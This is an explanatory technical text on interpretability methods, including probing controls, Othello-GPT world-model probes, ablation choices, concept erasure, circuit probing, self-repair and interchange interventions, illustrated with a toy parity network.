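Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave each position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control.

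As another baseline, Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings (the learned lists of numbers that stand for individual words). A linear probe on this untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, within a percentage point of the probes on both trained layers. Nearly all of the accuracy was therefore achievable without any learned processing of context.

The raw input is a baseline as well, and for some well-known results it turns out to be very strong. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could support. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

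(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One of the published studies that Garg rechecked predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Models had produced those conversations by role-playing users with the given attributes, so the text contained clues by design. The result held up much better for another study, which trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes reached 97% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the wording reached 49%.

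The floor depends on what the simple reader is allowed to compute. For "is x1 equal to x2?" in the parity network, a linear reader of the input gives a floor of 75%, and the linear probe on layer 1 recovers the whole gap between that floor and 100%. A nonlinear reader gives a floor of 100%, which leaves no gap to recover. Garg recommends stating the comparison before looking at the probe scores.

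Even a probe that passes all these controls may have found information the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe read the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word embeddings learned beforehand. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

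The automatic sorting by tense was imperfect, so the data may have included a few other tenses. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a different task, judging whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and probes could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it partly because they have spare capacity.

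### Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

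Li and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states encoded the board state. Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, little better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, but about 25% on an untrained network, so they could not have reconstructed the board from just any encoding of the moves. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

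That conclusion changed when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6%, against 75% with black and white labels. The parity network helps to explain the difference. A disc is black when it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or when neither is true, and a linear probe can't detect this kind of match, as with x1 and x2. The nonlinear probe had been working out the colour itself by combining "mine or yours" with whose turn it was. The untrained-network control could not reveal this, because that last step is easy only after a trained network has done the earlier ones.

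(The two papers disagree about the untrained baseline. Li and colleagues' figures imply about 72% accuracy for linear probes, while Nanda and colleagues give about 35%, which is lower than the 53% for calling every square empty. A properly fitted probe should at least match a constant guess, so the higher figure is the safer one to use.)

Both teams also changed the hidden states. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, and Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction. The network's predicted moves then mostly fitted the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the change. This shows that Othello-GPT uses the board, which no probe score could show.

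The network may not always need the full board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the output layer at every depth, as the logit lens does, and compared the result with their board probe. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves were often all correct at an earlier layer than the full board. A shortcut might suffice late in the game, because the board fills up and any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move. But changing the directions that encode the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network probably uses both the board and a shortcut. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and its board was linearly readable but played no part in its choice of move, whereas a four-layer network did use the board.

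Later work has narrowed the claim. Garg computed a baseline for Othello using only a record of who placed each disc and when, ignoring all flips. This baseline predicts 80% of squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe scores lower, at 74% in Garg's rerun, so its score is no evidence about flipping. The "mine or yours" probe reaches 99% and recovers 92% of the gap above the baseline. The 92% figure is better evidence than the raw accuracy because flipping is the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

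*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven types of language model and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on small new tasks and found that they did not generalise as they would if they relied on the board, even though they made legal moves nearly 100% of the time.

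These results conflict less than they seem to. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains networks on Othello variants where the same moves lead to different boards, defines a world model as a representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Othello-GPT meets that definition for the game it learned, and the definition doesn't require it to apply its representation of the board to anything else.

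### Readable and used

A probe's score depends only on the layers up to the one it reads. If we replaced every later layer of the parity network with zeros, a linear probe on layer 1 would still predict perfectly whether x1 equals x2, even though the network would give the same output for every input. A successful probe can therefore show that information is present, and in what form, but not that the later layers use it.

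A probe's accuracy often doesn't show where in the network the information matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the accuracy of a probe on the full hidden state of the model Chameleon-7B was saturated at every layer, but changing the hidden state had by far the clearest effect around layer 5. A probe's weights also don't reliably show which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into simpler features and found that those closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones driving the behaviour.

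In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied small transformers that had to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how many brackets were open, but erasing the directions they found barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket destroyed accuracy. However, further experiments showed that the erased directions help steer that attention.

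A failed probe is usually weaker evidence than a successful one. The 62.5% limit for "is x1 equal to x3?" proves that layer 1 lacks the answer only because we could list every hidden state. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that, in a large network, a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the place tested. The black-and-white probes on Othello-GPT failed this way at layers that held the whole board.

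A network can also use information that a probe fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the hidden state that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but replacing them had no effect on the answer.

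## Removing an answer and measuring what breaks

Unlike probing, ablation can show whether later layers use an answer. A researcher deletes or overwrites the part of the network they think holds the answer, runs the rest as usual and records which outputs go wrong. If the network uses the answer, only the outputs that depend on it should go wrong.

### What to delete and what to put in its place

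To remove an answer, researchers can delete a group of neurons, a direction in a hidden state or a set of weights. Deleting neurons also removes any other answers they hold. Deleting a direction is narrower, because the neurons keep whatever they hold along other directions. Deleting a weight cuts a single connection, so it can disrupt one computation without disrupting another that uses the same neurons.

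A neuron always passes on some number, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Zero is the simplest. The neuron's average value over many inputs (mean ablation) usually keeps later layers closer to their normal range. Copying the neuron's value from a randomly chosen input (resample ablation) gives a value the network actually produces.

The parity network shows how much this choice matters. H1 is 1 on the four inputs that begin 1, 0. Setting it to 0 makes the network treat x1 and x2 as equal on those inputs, so it misclassifies all four and accuracy falls to 75%. Setting both H1 and H2 to 0 makes the network treat x1 and x2 as equal on every input, so it misclassifies the eight inputs where they differ and accuracy falls to 50%.

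H1 and H2 each average 0.25 over the sixteen inputs. Replacing both with that average sets a to 0.5. The network then answers as if the pair differed, as it did in the earlier example with H3 and H4. Accuracy is 50% again, but the errors now fall on the eight inputs where x1 equals x2. The network treats any value of a from about 0.005 to 1 as "different", so 0.5 is not neutral even though it is halfway between "equal" and "different".

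The next table splits the accuracy by which pair decides the verdict. When x3 equals x4, the verdict depends only on x1 and x2, and when x1 equals x2, it depends only on x3 and x4. (The four inputs where both pairs match belong to both groups.)

| Ablation | All sixteen inputs | Left pair decides | Right pair decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 set to 0 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| H1 and H2 set to 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
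| H1 and H2 set to their average | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| H1 and H2 copied from a random input | 50% on average | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| All four neurons set to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Four of the five ablations give the same overall accuracy. Setting H1 and H2 to 0 gives the pattern we would expect if they hold the answer about the left pair. Setting them to their average instead ruins every verdict that depends on the right pair, so someone who saw only that row might conclude that H1 and H2 compare x3 with x4.

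In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put replacement values on a common scale, called the dose. They match each input with a partner that has the opposite answer. A dose of 1 keeps the original value, −1 substitutes the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint. Zeroing H1 and H2 gives a dose of 1 when x1 equals x2 and −1 when they differ, while replacing each with its average gives every input a dose of 0. In a trained network, the dose from zero or mean ablation varies from prompt to prompt, so two ablations of the same neuron may remove quite different amounts of its signal.

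### Erasing a direction

To erase a direction from a hidden state h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w,

where w is the direction, scaled to length 1. (*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives the same operation in matrix form.)

In the parity network, erasing H1 + H2 turns the two neurons into (H1 − H2)/2 and (H2 − H1)/2. These add up to 0, so the network treats every left pair as equal. Erasing H1 − H2 turns both neurons into (H1 + H2)/2, which leaves a and all sixteen verdicts unchanged. So later steps don't use the direction along which a probe read whether x1 was larger than x2. A probe along H1 alone answers that question just as well, but erasing H1 makes four verdicts wrong. The result of erasing can therefore depend on which direction the probe finds.

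Erasing a direction may also leave the answer in another form. Erasing H1 + H2 leaves H1 at 0 when x1 equals x2, and at 0.5 or −0.5 when they differ, so a nonlinear probe could still recover the answer every time.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT, an early language model, uses to predict words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, erases the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly with the target word visible.

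| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe predicted fairly well whether a word started a phrase (guessing gives 59% accuracy), but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasure hurt performance.

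In the control, however, erasing 585 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by nearly 38 percentage points, so much of the damage from INLP may have been unrelated to grammar. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and random erasure did more damage than INLP for two of them. For fine-grained parts of speech, INLP needed 765 projections in a hidden state of only 768 numbers. Word accuracy was 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after the random control.

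Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection erases the direction from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE works similarly and is proven to remove all linear information about the property. For fine-grained parts of speech, each method erased 45 directions. Word accuracy fell to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE, while erasing 45 random directions left it at about 94%. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech when it predicts words, but most of the fall to 12% probably came from erasing other information.

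Removing only 45 random directions is a weak control because they hold little information of any kind. As a second check, both teams therefore gave the true labels back to the model and retrained the layer that uses them. If erasure removed only the property, accuracy should recover. It returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to 92% after INLP.

Even a precise method for removing a property also removes whatever information is tied to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the removal of only the target information among the assumptions of amnesic probing. This assumption fails when one quantity determines another, as often happens in arithmetic.

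### Learned masks and the two-way test

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) studied tasks whose parts they already knew. They asked whether a network splits such a task into those parts or matches each input to stored templates of the whole combination.

The tasks were odd-one-out puzzles. In one, the network saw four images, three of which contained a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it. The network had to pick out the fourth image, which broke this compound rule. Each of the three compound rules for images combined two of the simple rules "inside", "contact" and "number" (of shapes). In the language tasks, the network saw four sentences, and one compound rule was that the subject and the verb are both singular. Another set of language tasks used a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to.

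After training a network on a compound rule, the researchers froze its weights and learned masks, which assign each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (delete). The kept weights form a subnetwork. They trained each mask so that its subnetwork could solve puzzles based on just one of the simple rules. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they adjusted a continuous value for each weight and gradually pushed it towards 0 or 1. They also added a penalty for each weight kept, which favours small subnetworks.

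The test uses two sets of puzzles. Each puzzle has three images that satisfy both rules and an odd image that breaks only "inside" in the first set or only "contact" in the second. If the network computes the rules separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do well on the first set and badly on the second. Deleting that subnetwork from the full network should reduce performance on the first set but preserve it on the second. If the network has only templates for the combination of rules, neither the subnetwork nor the rest of the network should do better on one set than the other.

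H1 and H2 in the parity network pass both halves of this test. With H3 and H4 set to 0, the network gives the right verdict on all eight inputs where the left pair decides and on half of those where the right pair decides. With H1 and H2 set to 0 instead, it gives the right verdict on half of the inputs where the left pair decides and on all of those where the right pair decides.

Lepori and colleagues tested the image networks ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, along with a small four-layer version of BERT. They also tried a vision transformer, but left it out because it didn't reach 90% accuracy on any task. They trained three copies of each network per task and learned three masks per rule for each copy.

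In all sixteen combinations of architecture, task and rule, the subnetwork performed better on its own rule than on the other rule. Deleting it usually hurt performance on its own rule more, as expected, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight of the sixteen: three of six for ResNet50, two of six for Wide ResNet50 and three of four for BERT. The clearest image result came from ResNet50 on "inside" and "number", where deleting either subnetwork left performance on the other rule mostly intact.

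In ResNet50, deleting the "contact" subnetwork hurt performance on "contact" but not on "number", while deleting the "number" subnetwork had no such selective effect. The paper suggests that the network computes "contact" in a small, separate subnetwork and "number" more diffusely. However, the "contact" subnetwork wasn't consistently smaller. In two of the three trained copies, the "contact" masks kept 6 to 8 million weights, while the "number" masks kept 0.2 to 0.7 million.

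Learning a mask is itself a form of training, so it could create a rule-following subnetwork that the original network never used. To check this, the researchers also learned masks on networks with random weights. Those masks produced subnetworks that favoured their own rule too, and for ResNet50 the trained networks did not differ significantly from the random ones in any of the six cases. The evidence therefore comes from the deletions, where trained and random networks differed significantly for all four rules in BERT but for only three of six in ResNet50. The exceptions were both rules in the "inside" and "contact" task, and "number" when paired with "contact".

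Two choices probably make even the deletion results look somewhat better than they should. For each trained network and rule, the researchers tried 24 mask settings and picked the one with the largest deletion gap on validation data. They then reused those settings for the random networks without searching again, which gave the trained networks an advantage. The results are still good evidence that ordinary training can put known rules in separable weights, though they don't show that it usually does. Pretraining on text made the separation in BERT more consistent, while pretraining on images made no clear difference.

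### Finding weights that compute a proposed answer

The masks in *Break It Down* need a complete task for each rule. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) removes this requirement. Circuit probing learns a mask that selects neurons in one block of a transformer, so that the block's outputs form a separate cluster for each answer. For "is the subject plural?", the outputs for plural subjects should point in a different direction from those for singular subjects. A deliberately weak classifier then checks the clusters, using one example per answer and assigning each new output to the closest example. Finally, the researchers delete the selected neurons, called the circuit, and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

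Circuit probing can distinguish between decompositions that always give the same output. One network learned to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. It could square the inputs and then subtract, or it could use the equivalent product (a + b)(a − b). Circuit probing found circuits for a² and b² but none for a + b or a − b, and ordinary probes gave the same result.

Another network learned two tasks that both used the remainder of a after division by 29. Task 1 also used the remainder of b after division by 31, and task 2 also used the remainder of c after division by 23. The table shows accuracy after deleting each circuit.

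| Circuit deleted | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a (both tasks) | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Remainder of b (task 1 only) | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Remainder of c (task 2 only) | 48% | 4.8% |

The separation is real but partial, because the task that should have survived still lost at least half its accuracy. The circuits for b and c differed in only one of the block's weight matrices, and the researchers deleted weights only there. Erasing the same quantities with LEACE left both tasks below 5% accuracy every time, so LEACE did not reveal the separation.

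LEACE failed more seriously on a network that computed a² + b. This task requires b but not b², and swapping experiments confirmed that the network didn't use b². Erasing b² still hurt accuracy, because anything that identifies b also determines b², so removing all linear information about b² destroys b. Circuit probing correctly found no working circuit for b², with its classifier scoring 54.9% where chance was 50%. But deleting the weights that the failed search returned also ruined the network's accuracy. Ablating a circuit is therefore informative only if the circuit has first been shown to compute the answer.

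In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues found a circuit for "is the subject plural?" in the attention block of layer 6. Deleting it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including on sentences with a distracting extra noun, a type the search had not used. Deleting equally large random sets of neurons from outside the circuit had no such effect. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found a circuit for pronouns such as "themselves" but none for subjects and verbs. Lepori and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove that a model lacks the computation.

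Researchers have since run ablations on larger models, though not always with learned masks. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as they judged statements true or false. They searched the weights for neurons and directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Replacing the values of one or two of these neurons with their values on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. It is encouraging that so few neurons had such a large effect in models of this size. However, a neuron that promotes the word "true" may only pass on a verdict computed in earlier layers, so we learn little from this about the sub-questions behind the verdict.

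### When later layers make up for the loss

A deletion can have little effect even when the deleted part matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deleted attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In a well-known example, GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that deleting all three heads changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for the loss. Deleting all eleven heads at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate deletions added together.

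Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. Their formula is

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution to it.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the deleted head's contribution.

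Some of this compensation comes from the rescaling that a transformer applies before its output layer. Deleting a head often shrinks the hidden state, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Replacing a head's output with zero (zero ablation) changes the scale most, and can raise the correct token's score even when the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the scaling factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

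Another cause is a later neuron that partly cancels the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no backup has taken over.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way. A backup that switches on when a signal is lost should stay flat until the loss reaches some threshold, and then respond. A part that always opposes the signal should change steadily with the dose. They varied the dose λ to the main neurons and fitted a straight line to each later part's contribution to the verdict:

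E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the contribution at the midpoint dose, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. Of the 81 later neurons and directions the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the part opposed the signal. The lines predicted the contributions fairly well at doses left out of the fit. But the researchers had selected these parts for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

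A researcher who sees little damage should therefore check whether anything else has become more important. Gong and colleagues do this by deleting each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the heads already known to matter. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

score(u) = effect of deleting u after the known heads are gone − effect of deleting u from the intact model.

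On GPT-2 small, this method ranked the eight documented backups far above most other heads. Its AUC (1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance) was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups do not respond to just any disturbance. In eight other models, adding heads found this way to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding the same number of random heads.

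### General damage and redundant copies

Zeroing all of layer 1 in the parity network gives 50% accuracy, the same as zeroing only H1 and H2. A fall in accuracy on one task therefore can't show that the network has lost one particular answer. Researchers can delete random parts of the same size to test whether any deletion would do as much harm. But a part can matter more than a random one because *every* task needs it, so they should also test outputs that don't depend on the answer. The inputs that fail also help distinguish the deletions. Zeroing H1 and H2 causes errors exactly where x1 and x2 differ, while zeroing the whole layer causes errors where the inputs differ within exactly one pair.

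Redundant copies cause the opposite mistake. Suppose we add a second copy of H1 and H2 to the parity network and let a be half the sum of all four neurons. Deleting one copy doesn't affect the other, so a is still 0 for equal pairs and becomes 0.5 for different ones. Since the network treats 0.5 as "different", all sixteen verdicts stay correct. Deleting both copies lowers accuracy to 50%. A researcher who deleted only one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the network never compares x1 with x2.

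When a network has two copies of the same computation, a learned mask tends to keep only one because of the penalty on each weight. Deleting that subnetwork then leaves the other copy working. This might explain why removing the small "number" subnetworks in ResNet50 had so little selective effect, although the experiment can't distinguish redundancy from a computation spread across the network.

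The remedy is to delete suspected copies together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. With Gong and colleagues' method, researchers don't have to try them all. It needs only two extra runs of the model per candidate for each input, but researchers must already know which heads to remove first.

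## Swapping answers between inputs

Ablation tests only whether certain outputs go wrong. When a researcher swaps an answer between inputs, the decomposition predicts a specific new output, often one that neither input would normally produce.

Resample ablation of H1 and H2 cut the parity network's accuracy to 50%. The decomposition predicts exactly which verdicts will change, and the network gives the predicted verdict every time, so the ablation did not simply damage the network.

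### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the network on s and records the activations at the location L that supposedly holds the answer to q1. The researcher then runs the network on b, overwrites L with the recorded activations and lets the run continue. Call the resulting output N(b, L ← s). If there are two sub-questions, the answer to q1 now comes from the source and the answer to q2 still comes from the base, so the predicted output is r(q1(s), q2(b)). Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output:

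interchange accuracy = (number of pairs where N(b, L ← s) = r(q1(s), q2(b))) / (number of pairs tested).

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. A decomposition is a causal abstraction of a network if the network and the hypothesised graph respond alike to every matched intervention. In slightly simplified notation, the condition that Geiger and colleagues give is

τ(N after i) = G after ω(i),

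where N is the network, G is the graph and i is a change to the network's activations. ω translates that change into a change of answers in the graph, and τ translates the network's state after the change into answers. In the parity network, i might set H1 to 0 and H2 to 1. ω(i) then sets the answer to "is x1 equal to x2?" to "no", and both sides must end with the same verdict.

Swaps use only values that some input produces. No swap between inputs of 0 and 1 will set H1 to 5, so even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't show what would happen if H1 were 5. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless say that perfect interchange accuracy for every sub-question means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the graph.

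### Every swap in the parity network

Here is one swap in full. The base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 0, 1, 1, 1.

| | Base | Source | Base with H1 and H2 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| H3, H4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a, b | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Verdict | no | no | yes |

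The left pair differs in the source and the right pair differs in the base, so the true decomposition predicts "yes". The rival that pairs x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 predicts "no", because x1 and x3 differ in the source but x2 and x4 match in the base. The network answers "yes", although it answers "no" to both original inputs.

With sixteen possible bases and sixteen possible sources, there are 256 such swaps. The next table shows how many give the verdict each hypothesis predicts.

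| What H1 and H2 supposedly hold | Swaps that match |
|---|---|
| Is x1 equal to x2? | 256 |
| Is x1 equal to x3? | 128 |
| The final verdict | 128 |
| Nothing that later steps use | 128 |

The rival's prediction is right when an even number of the four values (x2 and x3 in each of the two inputs) are 1. That holds for exactly half of the input pairs, so the rival does no better than chance.

The swaps separate the hypotheses only because they replace part of the hidden state and leave the rest. If we copy all four neurons of layer 1 from the source, the later layers receive nothing from the base, so the network always outputs the source's verdict. Any decomposition that is correct on ordinary inputs predicts the same output, so the rival now matches all 256 swaps. In a transformer, copying the whole hidden state at the last token near the end of the network also trivially transfers the final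 answer. One remedy is to take H1 and H2 from one source and H3 and H4 from another. The rival then again matches only 128 of 256 swaps, while the true decomposition still matches all of them.

### Resampling what a hypothesis calls irrelevant

A researcher can also check that the output stays the same when everything *except* the relevant answers changes. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced this approach, called causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes causal scrubbing's interventions as resampling that should preserve the network's behaviour.

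For the parity network, we start with any base input. We pick a random input with the same answer as the base input to "is x1 equal to x2?" and copy its H1 and H2. We then pick another with the same answer to "is x3 equal to x4?" and copy its H3 and H4. Everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant now varies at random, such as which of x1 and x2 is larger. The verdict never changes, so accuracy stays at 100%. To test the rival hypothesis, we would match the inputs on "is x1 equal to x3?" and "is x2 equal to x4?" instead. Those answers carry no information about a or b, so both become random and accuracy falls to 50%.

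In a deeper network, the researcher works backwards from the output and repeats the swap at each step of the hypothesis. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from any random input. The score is the share of the original performance that remains.

A hypothesis scores worse under scrubbing if it leaves out something that matters, but not if it includes something irrelevant. For example, the hypothesis that every part of the network depends on the entire input passes whatever the network does, because the only input that can replace the base input is the base input itself, so scrubbing changes nothing. A high score is therefore strong evidence only for a hypothesis under which a lot is irrelevant.

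### Learning which directions to swap

So far we have known which neurons to copy. In a trained network, an answer often lies along directions that share neurons with other answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two neurons that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

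h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8 ("true" if above 0)

Suppose we hypothesize that h1 holds x1 and h2 holds x2. The activations are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input 0, 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input 1, 1. Copying h1 from the source should give "true", since x1 would now be 1 and x2 is already 1. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false".

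The hypothesis is wrong only about where the values are stored. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden state back gives y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which equals x1, and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equals x2. If we swap y1 and then convert back to h1 and h2, the output is 0.08, which is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training:

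1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number k of coordinates to swap. Start with a random rotation R.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both hidden states.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back and finish the run.
5. Compare the output with the one the decomposition predicts, and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's own weights never change.
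6. After many such pairs, measure interchange accuracy on pairs that the training did not use.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 turn the base's hidden state into

h′ = R⁻¹(P R h(s) + (I − P) R h(b)),

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to 0, and I − P does the reverse. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes repeating the training with different values of k and keeping the best result. The search can also leave some coordinates unassigned. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as a place for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

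In the parity network, swapping a single coordinate, the one along H1 + H2, is enough for the left pair and matches all 256 predictions. However, the swap can produce states that the network never reaches on its own. With 1, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 0, 0, 0, 0 as the source, it leaves H1 at 0.5 and H2 at −0.5, although a ReLU neuron can't be negative. This doesn't affect the predictions here because layer 2 uses only the sum, but later layers of a larger network might respond oddly to such a state.

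Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy for the two comparisons in a trained hierarchical equality network. They also reached 100% with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The sub-question there was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the swapped part turned out to consist of two separate representations, one for each word. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swap succeeded even though the model had not yet computed that relation. The swapped part in the equality network did not split up this way. A perfect score can therefore mean that a network has only gathered the information it needs to answer a question, and researchers should test the finer questions too.

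Restricting the search to rotations also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights when the recodings can be arbitrarily complex.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the method to a general-purpose language model. It studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's early model LLaMA that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then stated the item's price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

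The researchers tested four hypotheses, each of which gives the right answer for every price. They extended distributed alignment search so that training also chose the number of coordinates to swap. They ran the search at seven of the 32 layers, on the tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

| What the swapped part supposedly holds | Best interchange accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
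|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the two bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| The two bounds themselves | 72% | about 60% |

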